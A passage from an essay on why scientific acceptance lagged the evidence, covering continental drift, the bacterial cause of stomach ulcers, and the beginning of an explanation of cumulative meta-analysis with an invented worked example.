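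Du Toit's best argument compared how rock layers changed within each continent with how they changed across the ocean. A layer usually changes with distance, as a beach deposit gives way to a deep-water one. He found several layers that changed more within South America, or within Africa, than between the two facing coasts. If the continents had always been an ocean apart, the samples from opposite shores should have differed most. A sunken land bridge would explain how animals crossed, but not why rocks thousands of kilometres apart were more alike than rocks on the same continent. Du Toit conceded that fossils could not settle the matter, because believers in land bridges could explain them too, if more clumsily.

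Schuchert's review accused du Toit of "special pleading" and argued that geologists had long known of such similarities and explained them. In 1933 he and Bailey Willis of Stanford proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had joined the continents from time to time and then subsided. Oreskes points out that the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were meant to explain, but American geologists widely accepted them. Du Toit's second book, *Our Wandering Continents* (1937), brought the geological evidence together and, according to *What kind of revolution occurred in geology* (1981), replaced Wegener's single landmass with two. The book had little effect in North America.

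### Weak forces and false speeds

Wegener suggested two forces that might move continents. One was a slight push towards the equator, caused by the Earth's rotation and flattened shape. The other was the drag of the tides, which he thought pulled the Americas westward. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that both were far too weak. Arthur Holmes summarised the results in *Radioactivity and Earth movements*. The push towards the equator was at most about 5,000 dynes per square centimetre, or half a percent of atmospheric pressure. The tidal force would have to be ten thousand million times stronger to have the effect Wegener proposed, and a force that strong would stop the Earth's rotation in about a year.

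These calculations ruled out the forces Wegener had proposed, but they did not show that the continents had stayed still. Since nobody could name a force strong enough to move continents, it was reasonable to consider drift unlikely before weighing the other evidence.

Wegener also got the speed badly wrong. He dated the opening of each ocean from a tally of twenty specialists' opinions on when the supposed land bridges had disappeared. This put the opening of the North Atlantic within the last ice age. For the ocean to have opened so recently, Greenland had to be moving quickly, and old measurements of its longitude seemed to support this. Wegener inferred that it was drifting west at about 30 metres a year, 300 to 1,000 times the average speed of the plates. British geologists who discussed his theory at a meeting in Hull agreed on little except that the North Atlantic could not be so young.

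In 1932 Hans Jelstrup used radio time signals to remeasure the longitude of Sabine Island, off East Greenland. According to the Manchester Guardian's *Wegener Theory*, he found that the island had moved 615 metres west since 1870, or 10 metres a year. After allowing for errors, he still estimated at least 250 metres, about 4 metres a year. The newspaper presented this as valuable support for Wegener. But at 10 centimetres a year, the island would have moved about 6 metres in those 62 years, and the older observations had a systematic error of at least 83 metres. No comparison of this kind could have detected the true drift, and a reader who trusted Jelstrup would have believed in drift partly because of a measurement error.

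### A mechanism that settled nothing

Holmes, an expert on radioactivity and the age of rocks, wrote to Longwell in 1927 that he could see no alternative to drift, and that he had reached this conclusion from "a position of strong prejudice against such processes". Like Wegener before him, he reasoned that land that once filled the site of an ocean could not have sunk, so it must have moved sideways.

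Holmes based his mechanism on the heat that radioactive elements produce in the mantle, the thick layer of rock beneath the crust. Even if most of the mantle produced only 1/700 as much heat as basalt, a common volcanic rock, its yearly output would equal the heat released by 62 cubic kilometres of molten rock as it cooled and solidified. The 1929 eruption of Vesuvius produced 0.012 cubic kilometres of lava. Conduction and volcanoes could not remove so much heat, so Holmes proposed that the mantle circulates. Hot material rises, spreads out beneath the crust, cools and sinks again, carrying the continents along. Old ocean floor sinks in front of a moving continent, and new floor forms behind it. He estimated that the currents moved at around 5 centimetres a year.

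Jeffreys's supporters could object that earthquake waves pass through the mantle as they do through a rigid solid. Holmes answered that a material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under a small force sustained for millions of years. The slow rise of Scandinavia since its ice sheet melted had already shown that the material below the crust flows vertically.

Holmes presented the idea to the Geological Society of Glasgow on 12 January 1928, and the society published it in 1931. Oreskes writes that Holmes's papers were widely read and cited, while Krill thinks most North American geologists never saw this one. Holmes had offered a paper to Schuchert, an editor of the *American Journal of Science*, who declined it.

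Wider circulation would probably not have settled the dispute. Holmes had shown that drift was possible but had no separate evidence that the currents existed. Krill notes that Holmes used Wegener's reconstructions to guide his calculations, so their agreement on speed was not independent confirmation. His paper also reviewed ten other proposed causes of crustal movement, which suggests such causes were easy to invent. The American Museum of Natural History's *Arthur Holmes* recounts that he called his ideas "purely speculative". The reasonable response was to consider drift more likely than before, perhaps by a factor of ten, and to look for a test.

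### American objections

Oreskes argues that American geologists rejected drift because it conflicted with three things they already believed.

American geologists were committed to the method of multiple working hypotheses, which requires a scientist to compare several explanations and not favour one too early. To them, Wegener seemed to have chosen a theory first and then looked for support. At a 1926 symposium on drift in New York, published in 1928, Willis complained that Wegener wrote like an advocate and not an impartial investigator. Yet in his own short paper in that volume, Wegener told his critics which deposits would refute him.

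American geologists also accepted John Henry Pratt's version of isostasy, in which the rock under high ground is less dense, so that columns of rock of equal width have the same mass down to one fixed depth. In George Airy's rival version, mountains stand high because the crust beneath them is thicker. The American surveyors John Hayford and William Bowie assumed Pratt's version and predicted the force of gravity across the United States very precisely. Drift would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which fitted Airy's version but contradicted Pratt's. Oreskes writes that American geologists therefore rejected drift and kept Pratt's version.

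The third commitment was uniformitarianism, the practice of interpreting the past by what happens now. Geologists used fossils to identify ancient climates, assuming that each kind of animal had always lived in the same climate. That assumption became unsafe if land and sea had once been arranged completely differently. Rollin Chamberlin of the University of Chicago repeated a colleague's remark that to believe Wegener, geologists would have to "forget everything which has been learned in the last 70 years".

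The Pratt case looks like an error of inference. Hayford and Bowie's success in predicting gravity did not prove that Pratt's model described the crust correctly, or rule out Airy's. The other two commitments are harder to classify. They are sensible rules that a whole national community applied more strictly to Wegener than to the narrow land links of 1933, for which there was less evidence.

In *The Validation of Continental Drift*, Stephen Jay Gould defends the older explanation that geologists dismissed drift because they knew of no mechanism that could push continents through a solid ocean floor. In his account, they explained away the supporting data with contrived arguments that seemed less improbable than drift. Some of the original texts support him. Coleman, after raising his objection about snowfall, wrote that he mainly doubted that continents could physically wander thousands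 of miles. Longwell also cited how tiny the known forces were.

Geologists had, however, accepted other movements without knowing their cause. The Dutch geologist Willem van der Gracht, who organised the New York symposium, reminded his audience that experts had once called it impossible for sheets of rock to have slid over one another in the Alps. Fieldwork had since proved that they had, though the mechanism was still unknown. Oreskes therefore seems right that the lack of a mechanism was not enough by itself to cause the rejection. It made drift less plausible to begin with, but better evidence of movement could have made up for that.

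The philosopher Henry Frankel, who wrote at length about the dispute, held that the evidence of the 1920s was indecisive and that the long disagreement was largely reasonable. Specialists could raise real difficulties with every solution either side offered, he argued, so geologists were entitled to hold back until drift solved some problem without leaving its opponents a serious objection. This did not happen until the 1960s. The disputes over the Boston deposits, the age of the North Atlantic and the Cape folds all fit this account. It explains why cautious geologists did not accept drift, but it explains less well why so many Americans treated the theory as bad science when their own method required them to keep it as one hypothesis among several.

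### Reception by country

Geologists in the southern hemisphere were the most receptive, but when the Royal Society of South Africa discussed the theory in 1923, most of the geologists who spoke suspended judgement and thought the matching mountains might have other explanations. By the end of the decade, according to Krill, most geologists in the southern hemisphere were using drift as a working hypothesis.

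In continental Europe, work in the Alps had already convinced geologists that Africa and Europe had moved hundreds of kilometres towards each other, and Krill describes their reaction to Wegener as mostly positive. *What kind of revolution occurred in geology* instead reports that support came almost entirely from the southern hemisphere. British opinion was divided. Lake reviewed Wegener's book scornfully, while John Evans, president of the Geological Society of London, helped to publish the English translation and wrote that nobody could safely ignore the idea.

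American reaction was the most hostile. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* suggests this was partly because few North American geologists worked on the southern hemisphere, so most were not studying the problems that drift explained. The strongest evidence was in South Africa, India and Brazil, and most Americans knew it only from books, which partly explains why reactions differed between countries.

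Language barriers and Wegener's professional status also hurt the theory's reception. His 1912 papers and the first two editions of his book were not published in English. The third edition appeared in English in 1924, but he had shortened its chapter on ancient climates, leaving the detail for his book with Köppen. Nobody translated that book for many decades, though van der Gracht published its maps in English in 1928. According to the USGS, most leading geologists saw Wegener as an outsider and a "mere meteorologist".

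Krill also accuses Schuchert of hiding evidence. Schuchert's review of du Toit quoted half of a sentence about fossils and left out the half that made it reasonable. In the 1924 edition of his textbook, Schuchert removed the arrows that had shown the direction of ice flow in India and Australia. Both changes can be seen in the published texts, but the motive is Krill's inference. Whatever the motive, students who relied on the textbook no longer saw one of the best reasons to doubt that the continents were fixed.

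### Magnetism in old rocks

The dispute reopened in the 1950s because of a new kind of measurement. Many rocks contain iron minerals that line up with the Earth's magnetic field as the rock forms and then keep that direction. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the magnetic poles. If *I* is the angle at which the rock's magnetism dips below the horizontal, and the field has on average the shape of a bar magnet's, then:

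tan *I* = 2 × tan (latitude)

A rock that formed at the equator has a magnetic dip of 0°, and one that formed at 30° latitude has a dip of about 49°. Measuring the dip therefore gives the latitude at which the rock formed, without relying on fossils, coastlines or glacial deposits.

Patrick Blackett's group in London and Keith Runcorn's in Cambridge, later in Newcastle, found that old rocks pointed to magnetic poles far from the present ones. Either the poles or the continents had moved, and at first most of the researchers favoured the poles. They could test this by comparing continents. The Earth has only one north magnetic pole at a time, so rocks of the same age should all point to it if the continents have stayed in place. Rocks from Europe and North America gave consistently different poles. According to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*, the difference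 disappeared when Runcorn assumed that the two continents had once been joined as Wegener had suggested, and this converted him to drift. By the late 1950s, results from India and Australia also favoured drift.

Most geologists did not follow him. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reports two reasons that historians have given: most geologists did not know the method well enough to judge it, and the specialists disagreed among themselves, so outsiders could wait and see. Waiting was partly justified, since rocks can acquire new magnetism long after they form. But the magnetic results agreed with the evidence of the 1920s and came from an entirely different source, so the two together were much stronger than either alone.

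### Stripes on the sea floor

After the Second World War, echo sounders showed that the ridge down the middle of the Atlantic is part of a ridge system that runs through all the oceans. The American geologist Harry Hess proposed in the early 1960s that mantle currents pull the crust apart at these ridges and drag it down at deep trenches. Robert Dietz added that volcanic rock erupts to fill the gap, and named the process sea-floor spreading.

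In 1912, half a century before seafloor spreading was proposed, Wegener published a similar idea. He suggested that the floor of the Atlantic was continually tearing open along the central ridge, that hot material was rising to fill the gap, and that older parts of the ocean floor lay deeper because they had cooled and become denser. He also guessed that currents inside the Earth moved the continents. By 1915 he had dropped the idea about the ridge, after expeditions brought up rocks from it that looked continental.

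Hess's proposal became testable when geophysicists established that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so that a compass needle would point south. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, and independently Lawrence Morley in Canada, worked out what should follow:

1. Molten rock rises at a ridge, cools and records the direction of the field at that moment.
2. The new floor splits and moves away on both sides, while more rock fills the gap.
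3. When the field reverses, the next strip of floor records the opposite direction.
4. The ocean floor therefore carries parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, in the same order on each side of the ridge.

The width of each stripe should equal the speed at which the seafloor on that side moves away from the ridge, multiplied by the time between two reversals. At 2 centimetres a year, a million years between reversals gives a stripe 20 kilometres wide. If geologists know the dates of the reversals from lava on land, they can predict the relative widths of the stripes at any ridge that spreads at a steady speed.

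Much of the magnetic data already existed because the United States Navy had been paying for surveys of the sea floor for military reasons. By 1966 American and British scientists had confirmed the prediction. If the continents were fixed, there was no reason to expect magnetic stripes, let alone mirror images whose widths matched a timetable from volcanoes on land, so the likelihood ratio favouring drift was enormous. Wyllie's *Plate tectonics, sea-floor spreading, and continental drift* describes how geologists calibrated the timetable for about the last 4 million years, then used the stripes to extend it to about 80 million.

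Opinion changed quickly, and acceptance can fairly be dated to about 1968. Eos, a magazine for Earth scientists, describes a private meeting in New York on 11 and 12 November 1966 as crucial. Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance* reports that in April 1967 some geologists found the evidence "formidable" while others did not yet consider it proof. In 1967 and 1968, Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker in California, and Jason Morgan at Princeton, showed that the movements fit a set of rigid plates turning on a sphere. A few petroleum geologists still rejected the theory in 1969, but by the early 1970s it was the unifying theory of the field.

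Counting papers would not date the change much more precisely, because authors rarely say they agree with a theory that everyone accepts. Skeptical Science's *Is the climate consensus 97%, 99.9%, or is plate tectonics a hoax?* checked 331 papers from two geology journals and found that 29% of the abstracts implicitly endorsed plate tectonics, none rejected it, and the rest took no position.

### When the evidence became sufficient

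Rough numbers help to estimate when the evidence became sufficient. Suppose that by 1931 the matching coasts and rocks, including du Toit's comparisons, were ten times more probable under drift than under its best rival, the ice and other climate evidence twenty times, and the shared fossils, given that continents cannot sink, three times. Together these would multiply the odds of drift against that rival by 600. Sorting the evidence into three groups avoids counting 51 overlapping similarities as 51 independent findings.

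A reader who took Jeffreys's calculations as a serious obstacle might have started with odds on drift of 1 to 1,000 and ended at 0.6 to 1. One who thought Holmes had removed the obstacle might have started at 1 to 100 and ended at 6 to 1. But the likelihood ratios behind these updates were chosen with hindsight, and halving each ratio to allow for that lowers the final odds to 0.075 to 1 and 0.75 to 1. A careful reader of everything in print in 1931 could therefore have judged drift either more likely true or more likely false.

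If the magnetic results of the late 1950s were twenty times more probable with drift than without it, they raise even the lowest of these four odds to 1.5 to 1. The evidence then became sufficient sometime between 1931 and about 1959, 9 to 37 years before drift was accepted. Scientists could have judged drift more probable than not before they had the evidence of the magnetic stripes, which was the first to leave almost no room for doubt.

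Missing data probably explain more than half of the 56 years between Wegener's first papers and acceptance. Du Toit's comparison and Köppen's climate maps did not exist in 1912, and the instruments and surveys that produced the decisive evidence came mostly after 1945. Limits of inference explain some of the delay in the first two decades. Osmond Fisher had described currents rising beneath the oceans and sinking beneath the continents in 1889, and Wegener had the right idea about the Atlantic ridge in 1912. If somebody had combined the two, Wegener might not have damaged his credibility by proposing tidal forces as a cause and claiming that Greenland was moving rapidly.

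Social causes mattered most between 1931 and the late 1950s. By then du Toit and Holmes had reached the right conclusion by sound arguments, and most American geologists had stopped considering drift. Their rejection may also have delayed the data, because few people design tests of an idea they think absurd. Oreskes writes that the matter rested for two decades after du Toit's book of 1937. It is unclear how much this neglect delayed the sea-floor surveys, since the Navy paid for them because of its own interest in the sea floor. Drift could more plausibly have been tested earlier by measuring the magnetism of old rocks on land, which required no ships.

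## Was the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers really ignored?

Peptic ulcers are open sores in the lining of the stomach or of the duodenum, the first part of the intestine. A spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most of them, and antibiotics can cure them. The usual story is that medicine could have discovered this most of a century earlier. Researchers saw spiral bacteria in the stomachs of dogs in 1893 and in human stomachs in 1906. In 1954 a prominent American gastroenterologist, Eddy Palmer, examined the stomach linings of 1,180 people and found no bacteria. Researchers then set the bacterial hypothesis aside until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, two doctors in Perth, Australia, revived it in the early 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. A history that Marshall co-wrote says Palmer closed gastroenterology to bacteriology "as if frozen in ice".

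### What Palmer's study did

Palmer used a stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly. Freedberg and Barron had found such bacteria in ulcer patients in 1940 and stressed the need for a silver stain, and Palmer cited their paper. His stain probably made the bacteria easy to miss without hiding them completely, since *Spiral bacteria in the human stomach* (Dubois, 1995) still lists it among the stains that pathologists can use to find them.

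Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested whether Palmer had stopped an active line of research. They searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers on the causes of peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his study, and analysed 162 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. By contrast, 145 contained "acid" or a word formed from it. Researchers had therefore largely abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published.

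A wider search found 10 papers from 1943–53 that mentioned both peptic ulcers and bacteria, and 13 from 1954–64. That is about 0.4% of all papers on peptic ulcers in each period, so there is no sign of a drop after Palmer. But most of the first 10 were about other matters, such as infections after an ulcer had burst, and a drop would be hard to see in numbers this small.

The analysis covers only English-language papers, most of them American, and begins in 1943, so it can't show whether earlier interest in bacteria faded slowly, collapsed or never amounted to much. Records from the period were also too sparse for Radomski and colleagues to count how many scientists cited Palmer. Still, no comparable evidence ever supported the usual story, which inspired a well-known mathematical model of how scientists share results.

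### Why bacterial research faded

Early bacteriologists blamed the wrong bacteria for ulcers. In 1907 and 1908 Fenton Turck proposed a common gut bacterium, but nobody could reproduce his findings. From 1915 Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci, which he thought travelled through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils, and he advised surgeons to remove the source. Later researchers could not reproduce his results either. Removing every such infection also proved dangerous and practically impossible, and people could have these infections and stay healthy. These failures counted against the whole idea of a bacterial cause, much as the failure of Lind's heated juice had counted against citrus.

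Meanwhile, other explanations gained support. "No acid, no ulcer" had been a popular saying since 1910. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could cause ulcers, and from 1943 he treated patients by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. The operation appeared to work and remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. In 1934 the psychoanalyst Franz Alexander attributed ulcers to suppressed desires, such as a wish to be fed. When ulcers became unusually common among soldiers in the Second World War, many doctors blamed stress.

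Many doctors thought that several causes worked together to produce ulcers. They did not see themselves as choosing between acid and bacteria. In 1950 Sullivan and McKell expressed this view as the ratio of everything that promotes ulcers to the patient's resistance to them. They included personality, emotional crises and heredity, and thought acid essential, but did not mention bacteria.

Acid and bacteria can both contribute to ulcers, because infection seems to increase acid secretion. Treatments that reduced acid were therefore about as likely to work if bacteria caused ulcers as if they played no part. Doctors who took the success of these treatments as evidence against bacteria made an understandable mistake, since nobody then knew that infection and acid were connected.

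### Could earlier evidence have settled it?

Before the late 1970s, doctors rarely had fresh stomach tissue from living people. They had stomachs removed in surgery and tissue from dead bodies. Spiral bacteria in a diseased stomach might have caused the disease or settled in tissue that was already damaged. Other bacteria might have come from the mouth. Most researchers who found bacteria in the stomach thought the bacteria had arrived by accident or after the ulcer formed.

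Comparing patients with healthy people would have helped, but less than it might seem. *Helicobacter pylori the Latent Human Pathogen or an Ancestral Commensal Organism* (Li and Perez-Perez, 2018) reports that the bacterium lives in more than half of the world's population and that only about one carrier in ten ever falls ill from it. About a fifth of Palmer's subjects, or some 236 people, were healthy. With a silver stain, he might have found bacteria in many of them and in many of his patients. That could have prompted a careful study of the association 28 years before the one in Perth, or convinced people that the bacteria were harmless.

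Other clues existed. *H. pylori* survives in the stomach by burrowing under the mucus and producing urease, an enzyme that generates ammonia, which neutralises the surrounding acid. According to a chapter in *Helicobacter Pioneers*, a collection of first-hand accounts that Marshall edited, researchers in Belgium and the United States found between 1955 and 1976 that bacteria produced the urease in human stomachs. This undermined the main objection to the bacterial hypothesis, that nothing could live in so much acid. In 1975 two British researchers, Steer and Colin-Jones, reported bacteria in 80% of patients with gastric ulcers, but misidentified the species. Dubois writes that scientists, who were then busy developing new ulcer drugs, largely ignored the finding.

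The most striking early case is John Lykoudis, a general practitioner in a small Greek town. The physician Kimball Atwood tells his story on the blog Science-Based Medicine. From 1958 Lykoudis treated ulcers and gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, as infections, using a pill containing three antibacterial drugs and vitamin A. He eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 people with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. In 1967 he asked the Greek health minister for a trial in which a state hospital would treat 50 patients with his pill and 50 with conventional medicine. The authorities refused, and in 1968 a disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas.

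Lykoudis's results were weaker evidence than the number of patients suggests. His notes do not record what happened to each patient, so the surviving evidence is mostly testimony from grateful patients. Ulcers often heal and return without effective treatment, and in later trials about 30% healed on a placebo. Lykoudis also could not say which bacterium he was killing. When regulators pressed him, he named one known species after another.

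The trial he proposed would have been much better evidence. The surgeon David Gorski, also writing for Science-Based Medicine, explains that doctors in the 1960s could have measured healing by X-raying each patient's stomach before and after treatment. Suppose ulcers had healed in 15 of the 50 patients on conventional medicine and in 30 of the 50 on the pill. That difference would be three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The trial could have shown that the treatment worked, but it would have left some doubt about why. Gorski notes that some antibiotics have other effects, such as erythromycin, which makes the gut move faster.

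Gorski thinks Lykoudis probably lacked the preliminary data that would justify such a trial by today's standards, and Atwood adds that Lykoudis behaved much like a quack. These are good reasons for disbelieving him, but weaker reasons for refusing a test on 100 patients that he was willing to let his critics run.

Doctors had also been prescribing antibiotics for other infections since the 1940s, but nobody noticed ulcers disappearing as a side effect. A patient who took one antibiotic for a sore throat would usually have kept the stomach infection and the ulcer, because the bacterium is hard to kill. Stomach acid breaks down some antibiotics, mucus keeps others out, and resistance is common. By 1995 the standard advice was to combine two or three drugs for at least a week.

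### Warren and Marshall

By the late 1970s, doctors could look into the stomach with an endoscope, a flexible tube of glass fibres, and pinch off a small piece of the lining. This gave Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital, a steady supply of fresh samples. In 1979 he noticed spiral bacteria in a sample from an inflamed stomach, and a silver stain made them much clearer. Marshall, a trainee, joined him in 1981.

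Warren and Marshall still needed to grow the bacterium to identify it. Laboratory staff threw away the first 34 cultures when nothing had appeared after 48 hours. The 35th stayed in the incubator for five days over the Easter holiday of 1982, and colonies appeared. They therefore got this evidence through luck rather than reasoning, although the technique was also new. According to Atwood, nobody had grown any related species until 1968, when researchers grew bacteria from mice.

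Between April and June 1982, Marshall's team took samples from 100 patients due for endoscopy. *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997) describes how separate departments coded the questionnaires, endoscopy reports and laboratory results, so that nobody could match them before the statistician did. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacterium. If half of all patients had carried it and it had no connection with ulcers, the probability of all 13 having it would have been 1 in 8,192.

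Chance was therefore a poor explanation, but the result did not show whether the infection or the ulcers came first. The ulcers might have made the stomach easier to infect, or something else might have caused both. When Marshall and Warren published the study in *The Lancet* in 1984, they wrote that cause and effect "cannot be proved in a study of this kind".

Marshall then tried to show directly that the bacteria caused disease. The last of Koch's rules for proving a bacterial cause requires the suspected organism to produce the disease in a healthy animal. Attempts with pigs failed, so in 1984, after an examination found his own stomach healthy, Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria. About a week later he was vomiting, and a second examination found gastritis and the bacteria. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) says the gastritis cleared up without treatment, but its companion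 paper says Marshall took an antibiotic on the fourteenth day.

Because the bacteria came before the tissue damage, the damage could not explain their presence. Even with only one subject, the experiment was therefore better evidence about gastritis than any association. But Marshall never developed an ulcer, although Weintraub's 2010 article in *Discover* was titled *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. Doctors could learn very little from this, since most infected people never get an ulcer and those who do have usually carried the bacterium for decades.

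### The eradication trials

Researchers can also test whether the bacterium causes ulcers by running a trial of a treatment that removes it. If doctors assign the treatment at random, the patients who receive it should resemble the others in diet, age, stress and other factors, including ones nobody has thought of. Any difference in outcome should then come from the treatment.

Between 1985 and 1987 Marshall and his colleagues gave 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers either cimetidine, which reduces acid, or bismuth, a metal compound long used as a stomach remedy that also inhibits the bacterium. Each patient also received either an antibiotic or a placebo, which made four groups. Bismuth with the antibiotic worked best, clearing the infection in 20 of 27 patients. The table gives the results of the main trials as Thagard reports them.

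| Trial, by year of publication | Ulcers returned, infection persisting | Ulcers returned, infection gone |
|---|---|---|
| Perth, 1988 | 84% in a year | 21% in a year |
| Houston, 1992 | 95% of 47 patients within two years | Not given |
| Austria, 1993 | 85% | 2% |

The Perth figures compare patients who lost the infection with patients who kept it, not the randomly assigned groups. The two sets of patients might have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they took their pills. The Austrian figures probably have the same problem, although Thagard describes them as a comparison between treatments. Few treatments of the time cleared every infection, and most patients who stayed infected relapsed, so 2% seems too low for a whole treatment group. This objection applies less to the Houston result, because all 47 patients whose ulcers had healed on an acid-reducing drug alone were still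 infected.

In 1991 the gastroenterologist Walter Peterson pointed out that bismuth turns stools black, so patients could guess what they were taking, and that it might heal ulcers by protecting the stomach lining rather than by killing bacteria. The Austrian trial avoided both problems by using two antibiotics without bismuth.

In February 1994 the US National Institutes of Health convened a panel of fourteen people with no stake in the question, who heard 22 speakers for and against. NIH's *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease*, the panel's statement, concluded that every infected ulcer patient needs both antimicrobial and acid-reducing drugs. The panel left open whether to treat infected people who had indigestion but no ulcer. February 1994 is a reasonable date for acceptance, although a few specialists remained unconvinced. One of them, John Graham, argued in 1995 that the bacterium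 might be a mere opportunist, because nobody had satisfied Koch's last rule for ulcers. Thagard replies that doctors accept bacterial causes for typhoid and leprosy without having reproduced the human disease in animals.

### When did the evidence become sufficient?

A sceptical specialist in 1983 might have put the odds that bacteria cause ulcers at 1 to 100. Suppose the results of the 100-patient study and Marshall's experiment on himself were together five times as probable if bacteria cause ulcers as if they do not. The odds then rise to 1 to 20, so it was still reasonable in 1985 to think Marshall was wrong. If we give the 1988 trial a ratio of only 10, because of the doubts about bismuth, the odds rise to 1 to 2. A ratio of 50 for the Austrian trial then raises them to 25 to 1. If we halve all three ratios to allow for hindsight, the final odds are still about 3 to 1 in favour of a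 bacterial cause.

A reader who gave no weight to the bismuth objection could have assigned the first trial a ratio of 50 as well, and reached better than even odds in 1988. The evidence therefore became sufficient between 1988 and 1993, one to six years before the panel met.

Thagard objects to this kind of calculation because he knows of no non-arbitrary way to choose the probabilities and doubts that doctors think in them. He explains the change by how well beliefs fit together. Two beliefs support each other when one explains the other, and they conflict when they contradict each other or compete to explain the same facts. In 1983 the bacterial hypothesis conflicted with the belief that no bacteria could live permanently in the stomach, and it competed with an acid theory that successful drugs supported. By 1995 the belief that the stomach was sterile had been abandoned, and the trials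 supported the bacterial hypothesis. Thagard's computer simulation of these links rejects the hypothesis with the beliefs of 1983 and accepts it with those of 1995. But he chose the links knowing that the hypothesis had been accepted, so hindsight may have influenced the simulation too. Both methods lead to the same main conclusion, that doubt was reasonable in the mid-1980s and hard to defend ten years later.

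Marshall was convinced by 1983, well before this. He had some evidence others lacked, including a patient whose stomach trouble had cleared up on an antibiotic in 1981 and a small trial in which bismuth reduced relapses. He was also new to the specialty and had a background in infectious diseases, so he probably found a bacterial cause more plausible from the start.

### Stubborn or quick?

Marshall met real hostility. In 1983 the Australian Gastroenterological Society rejected eight of the 67 papers submitted for its meeting, including his. *The Lancet* received negative reviews of the 1984 paper. Martin Blaser, an American specialist in infectious diseases, called a 1983 talk by Marshall "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard". According to Good Morning America, Peterson later recalled that Marshall came across as a zealot and called Peterson and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia".

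The speed of the change suggests that the profession was not closed to the idea. Blaser himself became a leading researcher on the bacterium, and other sceptics who set out to refute Marshall ended up confirming his results. Microbiologists, who had no acid theory to defend, took an interest as soon as they heard him speak in Brussels in 1983. The consensus panel met eleven years after the first letters in *The Lancet* and six years after the first large trial. Acceptance came sooner than Marshall expected, as he had come to think it would have to wait for a new generation of gastroenterologists.

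Atwood also points out that doctors accepted infectious causes for Legionnaires' disease, Lyme disease, toxic shock syndrome and AIDS in the same period, which suggests they had no general prejudice against them. He thinks progress depended on endoscopes and better ways of growing bacteria, not on doctors becoming less dogmatic. He seems mostly right about the years before 1982, but his argument does not excuse the Greek authorities, because their X-ray machines were good enough for the trial Lykoudis wanted.

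Lack of funding probably caused more delay after 1984 than stubbornness did. Drug companies pay for many large trials, but the antibiotics were old and anybody could make them, so no company stood to profit. Many early researchers used funds from other projects, and government agencies in the United States and Canada were slow to see the subject's importance. The makers of acid-reducing drugs had much to lose, but Thagard writes that they did not resist the new theory.

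### Changing the prescription

Many doctors were still prescribing only acid-reducing drugs in 1996, two years after the panel's statement, partly for practical reasons. These drugs were safe and made patients feel better, whereas the new treatment could require 15 pills a day and cause nausea and diarrhoea. Doctors also had little time to read trial reports, and some learned of the treatment from patients who had seen it on television or in a newspaper.

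The doubts about bismuth were a much weaker reason to wait, because they concerned the cause of ulcers. Doctors could have adopted the treatment before settling that question, as the Navy had with lemon juice. A doctor who thought bismuth had healed the stomach lining directly still had reason to prescribe it with an antibiotic, because ulcers came back less often in patients who had lost the infection. It was reasonable to wait for a second trial, but by 1992 there had been several.

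### Eleven years or eighty-eight

Acceptance in 1994 came 88 years after the first sightings in human stomachs, 40 after Palmer, 36 after Lykoudis and 11 after the letters from Perth. The longer of these delays mostly reflect the time it took to get the data. Nobody had grown the bacterium and shown how often it occurs with ulcers before 1982, or published a large randomised trial of removing it before 1988.

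Some of the data were missing only because nobody looked for them, since a silver stain could show the bacteria in 1940 and antibiotics were available a few years later. Šešelja and Straßer argued in 2014 that the bacterial hypothesis was worth pursuing in the 1950s, because its supporters could have answered each main objection with the methods of the time. Being worth pursuing is a lower standard than being probably true, and the hypothesis seems to have met it. Doctors failed to pursue it mainly because of errors in reasoning. They generalised from Rosenow's mistakes to all bacteria, treated the success of acid treatments as evidence against infection, and did not connect the urease in the stomach with the bacteria that pathologists kept seeing there.

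Social causes had a smaller but not negligible effect. They may account for a few of the eleven years after 1983, mainly because money for trials was short. Their largest effect may have come earlier, in Greece. If Lykoudis's pill worked, which nobody can now check, a trial in 1967 could have given doctors an effective treatment about twenty years before the Perth trial did.

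## How long are the delays when sufficiency can be calculated?

The sufficiency dates given so far rest on judgement, or on likelihood ratios chosen with hindsight. Treatments tested in many randomised trials require less guesswork. Each trial report has a date and lists the number of patients and deaths in each group, and random assignment makes the groups comparable. If the trials addressed the same question, a statistician can combine their results and calculate what a reader could have known in any given year. For several treatments this gives a delay of ten years or more, although stricter standards of evidence shorten some delays considerably.

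### Adding up the trials

A meta-analysis pools the results of separate trials. A cumulative meta-analysis repeats the pooling each time a new trial comes out. One common version works like this:

1. For each trial, divide the odds of dying with the treatment by the odds of dying without it. An odds ratio below 1 means the treated patients did better.
2. Take the logarithm of the odds ratio. Its variance is 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*, where the four letters are the numbers of dead and surviving patients in the two groups.
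3. Give each trial a weight of 1 divided by its variance, so that large trials count for more.
4. Take the weighted average of the logarithms. Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side.
5. Convert back to an odds ratio, and start again when the next trial appears.

The table shows an invented drug in five invented trials.

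| Trial | Deaths with drug | Deaths without | Odds ratio in this trial (95% interval) | Odds ratio in all trials so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.78 (0.30–2.07) | 0.78 (0.30–2.07) |
| 2 | 18 of 200 | 26 of 200 | 0.66 (0.35–1.25) | 0.70 (0.41–1.19) |
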